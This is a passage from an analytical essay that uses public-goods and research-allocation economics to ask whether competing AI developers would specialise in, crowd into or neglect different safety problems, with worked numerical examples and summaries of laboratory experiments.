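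Strong concern for all does better than before, because the volunteer's dilemma disappears. A keen developer adds 29 units if the others have put in 40, and nothing if they have put in 69. The total is always 69, although the model doesn't determine which developers contribute it. A second devoted developer therefore neither helps nor hurts, since one alone would provide the same total.

Distinct specialities and strong concern for all problems lead to the same coverage, but distinct specialities need only a quarter of the motivation. They also look better by the last column's standard, but only because fewer developers care about each problem. That standard leaves out the users and bystanders whom a safety failure would hurt. If we count them, 50% may be far too low in both cases.

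These figures depend on how gradually the chance of success rises. If developers are nearly certain where the threshold lies, the chance jumps from near zero to near one around it, and the assurance games and volunteer's dilemmas return.

### Why two actors rarely fund the same two goods

Economists usually study public goods that come in degrees, and mostly one at a time. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, asked what changes when there are several. In their model, each actor divides its income between private consumption and contributions to the public goods. The amount of each public good is the sum of the contributions to it.

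They found that two actors with different tastes will almost never both contribute to both goods. Suppose one actor wants twice as much of good X as of good Y, and the other wants the reverse. An actor that contributes to both goods must be satisfied with the ratio between them, or it would move some of its money from one to the other. But both actors face the same totals, so the same ratio can't satisfy both. If there are equal amounts of X and Y, the first actor moves its money to X and the second to Y, until at least one of them has nothing left to move.

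This happens even if their tastes differ only slightly. If two developers with equal resources care almost equally about honesty and resistance to misuse, but one slightly favours honesty and the other resistance to misuse, each will put all of its safety effort into the problem it favours. A clean division of labour is therefore weak evidence that developers have strong specialities. It is also weak evidence that the problems are getting enough attention, as later numbers show.

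Nakagawa (2019), in *On the Maximum Number of Players Voluntarily Contributing to Two or More Public Goods*, extended the result to any number of actors and goods. With *J* goods and actors whose tastes all differ, at most *J* − 1 actors will contribute to two or more goods, barring coincidences. The limit doesn't depend on how many actors there are. With a hundred developers and four safety problems, at least 97 developers would work on one problem or none.

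The proof rests on counting equations and unknowns. Each additional good that an actor contributes to adds an equation, because the actor has to be indifferent about which of its goods gets its last unit of money. If there are more equations than unknowns, they have a solution only by luck. Roughly speaking, the amounts of four goods have three independent ratios between them, and an actor that contributes to two goods fixes one of these ratios. If one actor contributes to all four, it fixes all three ratios, and nobody else can contribute to more than one good unless its tastes happen to match a ratio that is already fixed. Three actors that contribute to two goods each could also fix all three ratios, as could one that contributes to three goods and another that contributes to two.

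Iritani and Yamamoto (2004), in *Are Two Public Goods Too Many?*, also counted equations and reached a similar conclusion, but they further claimed that if an actor contributes to two goods, no one else can contribute to either. This is wrong, because in the example below an actor with 70% of the income contributes to both goods while the other actor contributes to one of them.

Real developers may spread their work more widely than this theory predicts. Itaya and Mizushima (2016), in *Should Income Inequality be Praised?*, point out that the result depends mainly on the assumption that contributions add up, with a unit from one actor as good as a unit from any other. This assumption is doubtful for safety research, because a developer's tenth honesty researcher may add less than its first misuse researcher, and some work has to be done on the developer's own models. Either of these would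 give developers with different priorities a reason to work on the same several problems.

### Too little, and in the wrong proportions

Cornes and Itaya's main example has two actors whose incomes add up to 1. Let *c* be an actor's private consumption, and *X* and *Y* the amounts of the two goods. The X specialist has utility *c* · *X*² · *Y* and the Y specialist has utility *c* · *X* · *Y*². Who contributes to what depends on how the income is divided, and there are five cases:

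| X specialist's share of income | X specialist contributes to | Y specialist contributes to | Amount of X | Amount of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/9 | Nothing | Both | A quarter of the Y specialist's income | Half of the Y specialist's income |
| 1/9 to 1/3 | X | Both | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | X | Y | Two thirds of the X specialist's income | Two thirds of the Y specialist's income |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Both | Y | 4/9 | 2/9 |
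| Above 8/9 | Both | Nothing | Half of the X specialist's income | A quarter of the X specialist's income |

If one actor has more than 8/9 of the income, it pays for both goods by itself, in the two-to-one ratio it prefers. The other actor keeps its money and accepts the amounts the first one provides.

When the richer actor has between 2/3 and 8/9 of the income, the poorer one contributes to its favourite good, but this doesn't change the mix. Suppose the X specialist has 0.7 and the Y specialist 0.3. The Y specialist contributes 0.19 to Y, and the X specialist adds 0.03, for a total of 0.22. If the split is 0.8 to 0.2, the Y specialist contributes only 0.09 and the X specialist adds 0.13. The total is the same, and there is still twice as much X as Y. The mix begins to shift towards Y only when the Y specialist has more than a third of the income. So a small developer with an unusual speciality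 might make no difference to how well its problem is covered, if a much larger developer adjusts its work to compensate.

Total provision is also too low. In this example, the two goods together would receive three quarters of all income at any efficient outcome, meaning one where no change could make one actor better off without hurting the other. They receive only two thirds whenever each actor has at least a ninth of the income. Provision rises above two thirds only if one actor has more than eight ninths of the income, because the other can then contribute very little.

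The mix is a separate problem. Cornes and Itaya isolate it by holding total spending on public goods fixed and asking whether a different split could make both actors better off. Suppose the X specialist has 2/3 of the income, so that *X* is 4/9 and *Y* is 2/9. The X specialist already has the ratio it wants, so it loses almost nothing from a slight shift from X to Y. The Y specialist values the last unit of Y at 1 unit of private consumption and the last unit of X at only 1/4, so it gains 0.75 from each unit shifted. Both would gain if it paid the X specialist to accept the change. Without such a deal, the X specialist has no reason to make the shift. If both actors have some income, only an exactly equal division of income produces the right mix.

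A generalist makes the right mix much more likely. Cornes and Itaya consider two specialists, one who prefers X to Y three to one and one who prefers Y to X three to one, and add a generalist who cares equally about both goods. If all three have equal incomes, each specialist contributes only to its favourite and the generalist contributes to both. When income moves from the Y specialist to the X specialist, the generalist moves contributions from X to Y, and the totals stay the same. The mix is right as long as each specialist has between about 11% and 42% of the total income. The generalist helps here by offsetting differences in the specialists' resources, whereas with thresholds it could help by topping up specialists who fell slightly short. Total provision is still only 79% of the efficient amount.

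Equal resources may not always be best. In *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare When Multiple Pure Public Goods Are Privately Provided?*, Itaya, Mizushima and Myles (2025) found that welfare has local peaks at some unequal divisions of income, as well as around the equal one. Concentrating income in one actor reduces free riding, but the goods provided then reflect that actor's preferences.

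Cornes and Itaya's model cannot represent the complete neglect of a good. Everyone's utility is zero if *X* or *Y* is zero, so somebody always contributes to each. Developers, however, may be content to leave a safety problem entirely alone.

### How much stronger specialities add

Two developers with equal incomes show how much difference the strength of a speciality makes. Give each an income of 1/2, and let its utility be

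*u* = *c* · (own good)^*a* · (other good)^(3−*a*)

The exponent *a* ranges from 1.5, where the developers have identical tastes, to 3, where each cares only about its own good. The case *a* = 2 is Cornes and Itaya's example with equal incomes. The exponents always add up to 3, so the developers differ in how they distribute their concern but not in its total amount.

For any *a* above 1.5, each developer contributes only to its own good. If it contributes *g*, it has *c* = 1/2 − *g* left. Contributing slightly more raises its utility in proportion to *a*/*g* and lowers it in proportion to 1/*c*. The two are equal when *g* = *a*(1/2 − *g*), so each good is provided at

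*g* = *a* / (2(1 + *a*))

The efficient level depends on what both developers gain from each good. One developer has exponent *a* for the good and the other has 3 − *a*, so the exponents always add up to 3. Replacing *a* with 3 gives an efficient level of 3/8, or 0.375, whatever the developers' tastes.

| *a* | Amount of each good | Share of the efficient level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (identical tastes) | 0.300 | 80% |
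| 1.6 | 0.308 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.357 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 100% |

At *a* = 1.6 the developers already divide the work completely, yet they provide hardly more than developers with identical tastes, so dividing the work doesn't close the gap by itself. Provision rises because a developer with a stronger speciality gets a larger share of the benefit from its own work: half at *a* = 1.5, two thirds at *a* = 2 and all of it at *a* = 3. It rises without any jumps, whereas in the threshold game a small increase in motivation can turn certain failure into certain success.

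At *a* = 3, efficiency is easy to achieve because neither developer benefits from the other's good. The goods are nominally public, but neither developer can free ride on the other.

If both developers favour X instead, the result is less balanced. With an exponent of 2 for X and 1 for Y, they provide 0.4 of X and 0.2 of Y. That is the ratio they both want, but each amount is 20% below the efficient level for their tastes. If they care only about X, they provide 0.6 of it and no Y.

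Specialities matter more as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are four goods and four developers, each with an income of 1/4, and the exponents again add up to 3. If the developers have identical tastes, they provide only 57% of the efficient level, because each now gets a quarter of the benefit from its own contribution. If each has an exponent of 2 for the good it specialises in and 1/3 for each of the others, they provide 89%, the same as with two developers.

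### Groups that are diverse, homogeneous or polarized

*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) uses differences in taste to explain why people give so much to charity. Standard theory predicts that in a large population nearly everyone will leave the giving to others, yet most American households donate. Chung's explanation is that people care about different causes, which models usually miss because they lump all charities together. Someone who cares most about animals can't rely on a donor who cares most about journalism to protect animals.

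The simplest version has two citizens and two goods, X and Y. Citizen 1 wants two units of X for every unit of Y, so its benefit depends on the smaller of *X* and 2*Y*. Citizen 2's benefit depends on the smaller of 2*X* and *Y*. If the goods are provided in equal amounts, Citizen 1 has more Y than it can use and is short only of X, while Citizen 2 is short only of Y. Each therefore pays for the good it is short of until the last unit is worth what it costs. A planner maximising total welfare would choose the same amounts, because an extra unit of either good would benefit only the citizen already paying for it.

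This is a special case, as Chung says. If several citizens share Citizen 1's tastes, they free ride on each other when paying for X. If the goods are less strictly tied together, some of the benefit from Citizen 1's last unit goes to Citizen 2, and Citizen 1 ignores it. In both situations, provision falls below the efficient level.

In a large population, the important number is how many people share each favourite. Chung compares a city that grows by attracting people like its existing residents with one that attracts people with new interests. In the first, the number of residents per favourite grows without limit, and the share of income each resident gives shrinks towards zero. In the second, that number stays bounded, and there is an equilibrium in which the share doesn't shrink to zero, although Chung doesn't rule out others in which people give very little. By the same logic, new developers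 who share an existing speciality would add little, while those with new specialities could keep effort up.

Chung then ranks three kinds of group, each with two members:

- In a homogeneous group, both members have the same favourite good.
- In a diverse group, each has a different favourite and also gets some benefit from the other's.
- In a polarized group, each member's favourite does harm in the eyes of the other. Chung's example is abortion rights and gun rights in the United States.

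The diverse group provides the most of any single good, the homogeneous group less and the polarized group the least. This ranking depends on the goods being complements, meaning that a member values its favourite good more when the other good it likes is well supplied. Two safety problems might be complements if, for example, making a model honest is worth more when the model is hard to trick into misbehaving. If the goods were not complements, all three groups would provide the same amount of a given favourite, but the diverse group would provide two useful goods and the homogeneous group only one.

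More provision doesn't always leave members better off, because members of a homogeneous group split the cost of the good they all favour. Suppose each member has an income of 1 and values *x* units of its favourite good at 2(*x* − *x*²/2), ignoring complementarity for simplicity. The total contribution to a favourite is then 0.5 in every group. In the homogeneous group, each member contributes 0.25 and gets a payoff of 1.5. In the diverse group, each contributes the full 0.5 to its own favourite and gets 1.25 plus whatever it gains from the other member's. Its payoff is 1.325 if it values the other good a tenth as much as its own, which is less than in the homogeneous group, and 1.625 if it values the other good half as much, which is more.

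The break-even point in this example is one third. Chung proves more generally that the diverse group is better off if members value each other's favourite at least half as much as their own, and that the homogeneous group is better off if they barely value it. A member of a polarized group is always worse off than it would be alone.

Developers can therefore be better off when fewer safety problems are covered. Two developers that share a speciality may both be happier than two that don't, because they split the burden of the one problem they care about, but neither works on the other problem.

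A good that is nobody's favourite may get no funding even in a diverse group. Chung considers an aid organisation with two donors that works in four conflict zones. Each donor cares about a different zone three times as much as about any other, so two zones are neither donor's favourite. If the organisation collects for each zone separately, these two get nothing. If it collects for all four together, donors give less because their money may not go where they want it. The organisation does better with two funds, each combining one donor's favourite zone with a neglected one. Wherever the next crisis occurs, the money available for it then averages 0.6, compared with 0.33 under either other scheme. A safety problem without a specialist might likewise attract more work if someone combined it with a problem that a developer already cared about.

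### When one gap undoes the rest

Whether partial coverage has any value depends on how harm happens. If one safety failure leads to fraud and another to false medical advice, preventing either is worthwhile. But if criminals can get the same dangerous help from a model in four ways, blocking three may only lead them to use the fourth.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called the corresponding public good a weakest-link good, meaning that the amount available to everyone is the smallest amount that anyone provides. For a best-shot good, the amount available to everyone is the largest that anyone provides.

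A small change to Chung's two-citizen example shows that specialists can get stuck providing less when the benefit depends on the weakest link. Suppose both citizens need X and Y in equal amounts, so each citizen's benefit depends on the smaller amount. Citizen 1 now gains nothing from providing more X unless Citizen 2 also provides more Y. If *G* units of benefit are worth 1.2√*G* to each citizen, Chung's original pair always provides 0.36 of each good. The pair that needs equal amounts may also reach 0.36, but it can get stuck at any level down to 0.09. Below 0.09, each citizen would find it worthwhile to provide more of both goods alone.

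In the strictest case, no solution is worth anything until every problem is solved. Suppose there are five developers and five problems, and each developer can solve a different one at a cost of 1. Solving all five is worth 1.25 to each developer. A developer that does its part loses 1 for certain and gains 1.25 if the other four succeed. It should do its part only if it thinks the chance that all four will succeed is at least 1/1.25 = 0.8. If it thinks their chances are independent and equal, it must be about 95% sure of each.

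This is an assurance game again. In the original theorem, a motivation of 1.25 was enough by itself, but here a specialist with that motivation still depends on all the others. Specialities still settle who should do what, but they no longer remove the need for trust.

As in the stag hunt, the required confidence rises with the number of participants. With ten developers and ten problems, each developer needs to be nearly 98% sure that each of the others will do its part. The required confidence falls as the value of full safety rises. If five developers valued full safety at 10 instead of 1.25, about 56% would be enough. Any developer that valued it at more than 5 would also be willing to solve all five problems alone, if it had the staff and expertise.

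Trusting the others to try isn't enough if they may fail. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of solving its problem if it tries. All five then succeed only 59% of the time, so the expected value of full safety is 1.25 × 0.59 = 0.74, which is less than the cost of doing one's part. Nobody would start, even if everyone knew the others would try their hardest. Each developer would need a nearly 96% chance of success for the work to be worthwhile.

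If solutions are certain to work and everyone can see when one is finished, developers can solve the problem of trust by taking turns. Once four problems are solved, the fifth developer gains 0.25 by solving the last one. The fourth developer can predict this, so it solves its own problem too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer back to the first. But recognising a finished solution is hard when experts disagree about whether a real model is safe enough.

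## Whether competing developers would choose different problems

Bindewald's theorem assumes actors already care about different goals, but companies can change their priorities and may drop a speciality that doesn't benefit them. Whether specialities would last among competing developers depends on what a developer gains by solving a safety problem, and how much of that gain it loses when a rival works on the same problem.

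The volunteer's dilemma leaves out part of that gain. A developer with a good safety method may win customers, recruits and scientific credit, and a rival with an equally good method takes a share of them. When this private reward is the main motive, developers want to do the work themselves and prefer that nobody else does.

### How a shared prize spreads people out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use crystallography and won't find the structure if that method fails.

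Chemists who only want to win a prize divide themselves better between research methods. Kitcher assumes that if a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning the prize. As more chemists use crystallography, the more promising method, each one's chance shrinks, until a chemist does better by switching to the less promising method.

Suppose 16 chemists are divided between crystallography and model-building, and the *n* chemists using a given method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*n*/2)). This is one of Kitcher's formulas with numbers filled in. Let *p* be 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and assume, as Kitcher does for simplicity, that at most one method can work.

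| | Using crystallography | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 16 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 10 | 6 | 78.2% |
| Best possible division | 9 | 7 | 78.5% |

The split of 10 and 6 is stable because switching methods would lower any chemist's chance of the prize, from 5.0% to 4.2% for a crystallographer and from 4.8% to 4.5% for a model-builder. The chemists don't need to know these figures exactly. Kitcher thinks a rough sense that one method has too many people on it could have much the same effect.

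Prize-seekers can still get stuck if a method needs several people before it has much chance of working. Suppose instead that a method reaches its full potential with six people and achieves very little with one. Kitcher has a formula for this case too. When all 16 chemists use crystallography, each has a 3.1% chance of the prize. The first to leave would have only a 2.2% chance, so nobody leaves. But two chemists who left together would each have a 3.9% chance, and others would then follow.

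Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can move several people to a problem at once. A large AI developer can already do this, so it should be able to start work on a neglected problem more easily than an individual researcher could. A small developer might still have too few people to do so.

### Four developers sharing a reward

Kitcher's chemists choose between methods for solving one problem. The same arithmetic works for several problems, although crowding then leaves a whole problem unsolved.

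Suppose four developers each choose one of two safety problems. Anyone who works on a problem solves it, and the developers who solve the same problem split its reward equally. The first problem pays 5 and the second pays 1. If all four choose the first, each gets 1.25. A developer that switched to the second would get only 1, so all four stay with the first and the second goes unsolved.

If the second problem is worth 1.5, one developer moves to it. The other three then get 1.67 each from the first problem. None of them follows, because it would have to split the 1.5 and would get only 0.75, so the developers solve both problems.

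Covering four problems with four developers requires more equal rewards. If each developer works on a different problem, the one with the lowest reward could switch to the problem with the highest and get half of that reward, so this arrangement is stable only if the lowest reward is at least half the highest. If one problem has a reward of 5 and the other three have rewards of 1.5 each, three developers work on the first problem, one works on another, and two problems go unsolved.

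Having more developers helps cover more problems here. If six developers split the reward of 5 for one problem, each gets 0.83, so even a problem with a reward of 1 becomes attractive. This is the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, because developers must do the work to get a share of the reward.

These calculations don't depend on how much a problem matters to the public. Even if the problem with a payoff of 1 were ten times as important as the one with a payoff of 5, four developers would still not work on it.

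The private reward for working on a problem may often differ from the problem's importance in this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is the use of AI to make intimate images of someone without consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a case in which the buyer bears the costs of an unsafe model. Its buyers are travel agencies that run a customer-service chatbot on another company's AI model, and they are willing to pay for more safety training because they bear these costs. We might therefore expect several developers to work on failures that hurt paying customers, and fewer to work on failures that hurt everyone else.

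Making rewards proportional to importance wouldn't necessarily fix this. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren modelled how scientists choose problems when they compete for credit. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their main finding is that research communities may have to over-reward work on their key challenges to make sure someone solves them.

For example, if four developers share a reward of 4 for an easy problem that any of them could certainly solve, each gets 1. A hard problem that is twice as important has a reward of 8, but a developer working on it alone has only a 10% chance of success, so the average reward is 0.8. Nobody tries it, even though three of the four developers add nothing to the easy problem. To attract one of them, the hard problem's reward would have to be more than 10, which is more than its importance justifies.

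### Crowding into the best problems

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue that competitors in markets also crowd into the most attractive problems, even when innovators receive the full social value of what they discover. That assumption removes the usual explanation for misdirected research.

Their simplest model has two researchers and two problems. With their illustrative chances of success, one researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8 and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Let the problems be worth 2 and 1:

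| | Expected value of what they solve | Expected number of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both work on the better problem | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One works on each | 1.125 | 0.75 |

The two researchers would produce more expected value in total by splitting up, but neither wants to switch to the other problem. A researcher who shares the better problem expects 0.5, while one who works alone on the other expects 0.375. The second researcher on the better problem adds only 0.25 to its expected value. The rest of that researcher's 0.5 is value the first researcher would have expected to receive by working on it alone.

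When there are many researchers, they move between problems until the average reward per researcher is the same on each. The best allocation would instead equalise what the last researcher to join each problem adds. In the standard model of a patent race, this difference leaves too many researchers on valuable or easy problems and too few on the rest. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one.

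They find that the losses can be far larger if researchers move on to new problems after each discovery. One reason is that a valuable problem left open is still worth something, because someone can solve it later. A competitor has little reason to care about this, since someone else will probably get the reward. So competitors rush to solve the best problems and leave a worse selection for later.

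These results are consistent with Kitcher's. In both models, people who work on the same thing share its reward equally. The outcome looks better in Kitcher's analysis because he compares it with everybody picking the same method, while Hopenhayn and Squintani compare it with the best possible allocation. The prize-seeking chemists also had one person too many working on crystallography. Competition for a shared reward seems to produce some specialisation, but less than would be best for coverage.

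Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, add that firms race towards easy projects of lower value, and towards difficult ones where they can keep more of the value. In AI safety, this could mean several developers working on a filter that is quick to build and leaving a more important but slower problem until later. Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may not correct the direction of research, because the right policy depends on what firms could have discovered but didn't. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines of research, possibly with money from private donors or groups of firms. In the example with rewards of 5 and 1, a subsidy of just over 0.25 for the second problem would be enough.

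### The cost of falling behind

So far we have considered only competition over safety, but developers also compete to build the most capable models. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety work slows a team down. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

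Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the AI is now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

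*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and four teams choose 0.25, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Halving the enmity between the four teams would bring it back to 50%. (Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger, although *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that it sometimes reduces it.)

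Every team in this model cares about preventing a disaster, but teams cut safety because caution makes them more likely to lose. Bindewald's payoffs omit this disadvantage, since an actor's payoff doesn't depend on what its rivals do with the effort they save.

An AI developer can put those savings directly into competing with its rivals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The paper's reference allocation gives 50% to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Any increase in the safety share has to come from capabilities research or customers.

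Suppose one developer specialises in honesty and another in resistance to misuse. Each would pay up to 200 to see its own problem solved and nothing for the other's, and each problem costs 100 to solve. Without a race, both do the work and gain 100. Now suppose they are racing, and a developer that does its safety work while its rival skips theirs falls behind and loses 120 in business. Doing the work alone then costs a developer 220, more than the 200 it would pay to see the problem solved.

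Neither falls behind if both do the work. A developer's payoff therefore depends on its rival again:

| | Rival does its safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does its safety work | 100 | −20 |
| Developer skips it | Value of getting ahead | 0 |

If getting ahead is worth 50, the developers are in an assurance game, and each wants to do its work if it is at least 29% sure that the other will. If getting ahead is worth 120, which is also what the rival loses, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both skip the work.

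Distinct specialities prevent free riding on safety solutions, but developers are still tempted to gain ground while a rival is busy with safety. In this example, a specialist would keep working on its problem despite losing ground only if its motivation exceeded 220, instead of 100. Losing ground also discourages work on some problems more than others, because a more honest model might attract enough customers to make up for a delay, while a secure test environment probably wouldn't.

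In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also took account of their opponent's previous actions.

Competing firms may be able to avoid the worst outcome without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and that risk a disaster if their capabilities run ahead of safety. When the firms are equally capable, they both pause if they are not too far past the safe level, and race if they are further past it. But safety improves on its own in this model, so neither firm chooses which safety problem to work on.

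Other recent race models also treat safety as a single quantity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fixes the share of research that goes to safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has a "generalist" and "specialist" companies that adapt its technology for particular uses, but all of them invest in the same kind of safety. These models can show when competition reduces safety work overall, but not which problems developers would drop first.

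In models where developers share rewards, having more developers makes it more likely that someone takes up a less popular problem, but in models where they race, it can reduce the effort available for any safety problem. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold an industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Splitting one large developer into four might therefore make safety research more varied but reduce the total amount.

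Similarity between developers may worsen the race to release AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely correlated. They also describe the opposite problem, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experience. However, developers with similar technology could still have different safety priorities.

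### Whether companies differ as much as people

The wide variation in Bindewald's survey of social priorities is the main evidence that people differ enough for something like the theorem to apply. But the respondents were individuals stating their own preferences, with no risk of losing customers if they chose the wrong goal. Leading AI developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, compete for the same investors and often answer to the same regulators. If they all face rewards of 5 and 1, their founders' personal priorities may make little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. They may have done so because of shared pressure, or because some measures are worth having in every company.

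Personal conviction can still change some developers' choices. Kitcher thought that perseverance and personal loyalties might keep some scientists on unpopular lines of research, to the benefit of everyone else. In the example with rewards of 5 and 1, a developer moves to the second problem if its leaders or staff care enough about that problem to accept a reward 0.25 lower. A company also has a commercial reason to keep working on a subject if its researchers would leave should it stop.

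The best reply to the worry about shared pressures is that developers can gain reputation by being different. The fifth company to announce work on resistance to misuse gets little attention, while the only one known for honesty research may attract the customers and researchers who care most about honesty. Suppose a developer gets a bonus for being the only one working on a problem. If two problems are worth 5 and 1, any bonus above 0.25 is enough to move one developer from the first to the second.

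With four problems that pay 5, 1, 1 and 1, the bonus has to be at least 1.5 to keep each developer on a different problem. Otherwise a developer would give up its speciality to share the largest problem and get 2.5. So reputation would have to be worth more than everything else a developer gains from solving one of the smaller problems. That seems possible for problems that customers, journalists or potential recruits can easily understand. It seems less likely for something like a secure test environment, which outsiders rarely see.

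A developer can also become known for a speciality without solving the problem. It only needs to do visibly more than its rivals, and if they do nothing, this may take much less than the 100 units the problem requires.

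## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can pay people according to a model's payoffs and see whether they behave as the theory predicts. A direct test of Bindewald's theorem would offer each group of four people four goods to fund. Each good would be worth more to one member than it cost, and that member could fund it alone. The test would compare these groups with others whose members all had the same priorities. None of the experiments below does all of this, so each bears on only part of the argument.

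### Different favourites when a group can fund only one good

In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to combine several threshold goods with members who differ in their resources or preferences. They recruited 240 people, mainly undergraduates in Venice, and put them in groups of four that stayed together for 12 periods. In each period a group had 220 tokens in total, and a good needed 132 to reach its threshold. A token was worth 2 points to a member who kept it. If a good reached its threshold, every member got 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus. If it fell short, the contributors lost the tokens they had put in it.

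In the simplest version, every member had 55 tokens and got the same bonus of 30 from any of four goods. Four other goods had lower bonuses, and no group ever funded them. If the members split the cost of one good equally, each earned 206 points, compared with 110 if they all kept all their tokens.

A second version gave each member a different favourite, with a bonus of 39 for that member and 27 for the others. After an equal split, the member whose favourite was chosen earned 215 points and the others earned 203. Each member therefore stood to gain at least 93 points by agreeing, and only 12 points depended on whose favourite they chose. Two further versions divided the tokens unequally, giving the members 34, 48, 62 and 76.

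| Tokens | Favourite goods | Periods in which the group funded a good |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 50.0% |
| Equal | Different for each member | 34.4% |
| Unequal | None | 53.9% |
| Unequal | Different for each member | 56.7% |

When members had equal tokens, the success rate was 34.4% with different favourites and 50.0% without them. There were only 15 groups in each version, and this gap is not statistically significant overall. Among the less successful groups, however, those with equal tokens and different favourites did significantly worse than those in any other version.

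This doesn't count against the theorem, because the situation the theorem describes couldn't arise in the experiment. A group had enough tokens to fund only one good. That good needed 132 tokens, and even the richest member had little more than half that number. Nobody would have wanted to contribute all 132 alone, since those tokens were worth 264 points if kept and would have earned at most 171 if contributed. The members therefore had to agree on one good, and having different favourites made that harder. Similarly, four developers whose combined staff could solve only one safety problem might solve none if each preferred a different problem.

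Unequal tokens seem to have settled the disagreement. When members differed in both tokens and favourites, about 96% of the successes were on the richest member's favourite. The other members favoured that good from the first period, before they had seen what the richest member would do. Corazzini and colleagues think it served as a focal point, meaning that people supported it because they expected others to. Groups also tended to keep funding the good they started with. Of the 60 groups, 49 funded only one good, and only 2 ever switched.

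Following the richest member is sensible if the group can afford only one good, but if there are four problems and enough staff for all of them, it could leave three neglected. Smaller developers might join the largest developer's favourite project because it looked most likely to succeed, even if they cared more about something else.

Preferences did affect how much people gave. In the groups that succeeded most often, a member gave about 3 or 4 tokens more per period when the group was funding that member's favourite. A member who had 10 more tokens than another gave about 8 or 9 more. Giving members unequal numbers of tokens didn't make success less likely here, although *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players* (2023) reviews experiments with a single good in which it did. In those experiments, the rich often gave more than they would have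 in an equal group, but the poor gave so much less that the total fell.

### Telling people where effort is short

People with no favourites might still divide themselves well between goods if they knew how much each good needed. Takeuchi and Seki (2020) tested this in *Coordination and free-riding problems in the provision of multiple public goods* with 112 people, nearly all undergraduates, at a Japanese university. Their main example is a blood bank, which can't store surplus summer donations until winter.

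Groups of four played for ten rounds. In each round, every member had 500 points and could give them all to good A, give them all to good B or keep them. A useful contribution earned every member 250 points, so the contributor lost 250 while the group gained 500. But each good could use only one, two or three contributions, and the two together could use at most four. Any extra contributions earned nothing. These limits changed from round to round. Some groups saw them before choosing, while the others knew only that all six possible combinations were equally likely.

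The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a purely selfish person would never contribute. Even so, people chose to contribute 34.8% of the time with the information and 37.5% of the time without it. The difference is not significant.

The information did affect where people gave. When one good needed two contributions and the other needed one, 27.9% of informed members gave to the first and 7.6% to the second. In a group of four, that is an average of 1.1 contributions to the good that needed two and 0.3 to the good that needed one. The pattern was similar when the goods needed three and one, at 30.3% and 9.2%.

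Knowing that few contributions were needed made people less willing to contribute. The share of informed members who contributed was 41.4% when the two goods needed four contributions in total, 35.5% when they needed three, and 7.8% when they needed two. Takeuchi and Seki suggest that people held back for fear of duplicating someone else's contribution. If each good needs one contribution and four people could make it, each person has some reason to think that someone else will.

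These effects roughly cancelled out. Takeuchi and Seki score a group's earnings from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Informed groups averaged 0.569 and uninformed groups 0.526, which is not a significant difference. Informed groups gave too much to one of the goods in 7% of rounds, compared with 18% for uninformed groups. But each kind of group met both needs exactly only about 6% of the time, mostly because too few people gave.

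A public list of neglected safety problems might similarly stop developers with the same priorities from duplicating each other's work, without leading any of them to do more. The experiment can't show how specialists would respond, because every member valued both goods equally.

### How many contributors a good needs

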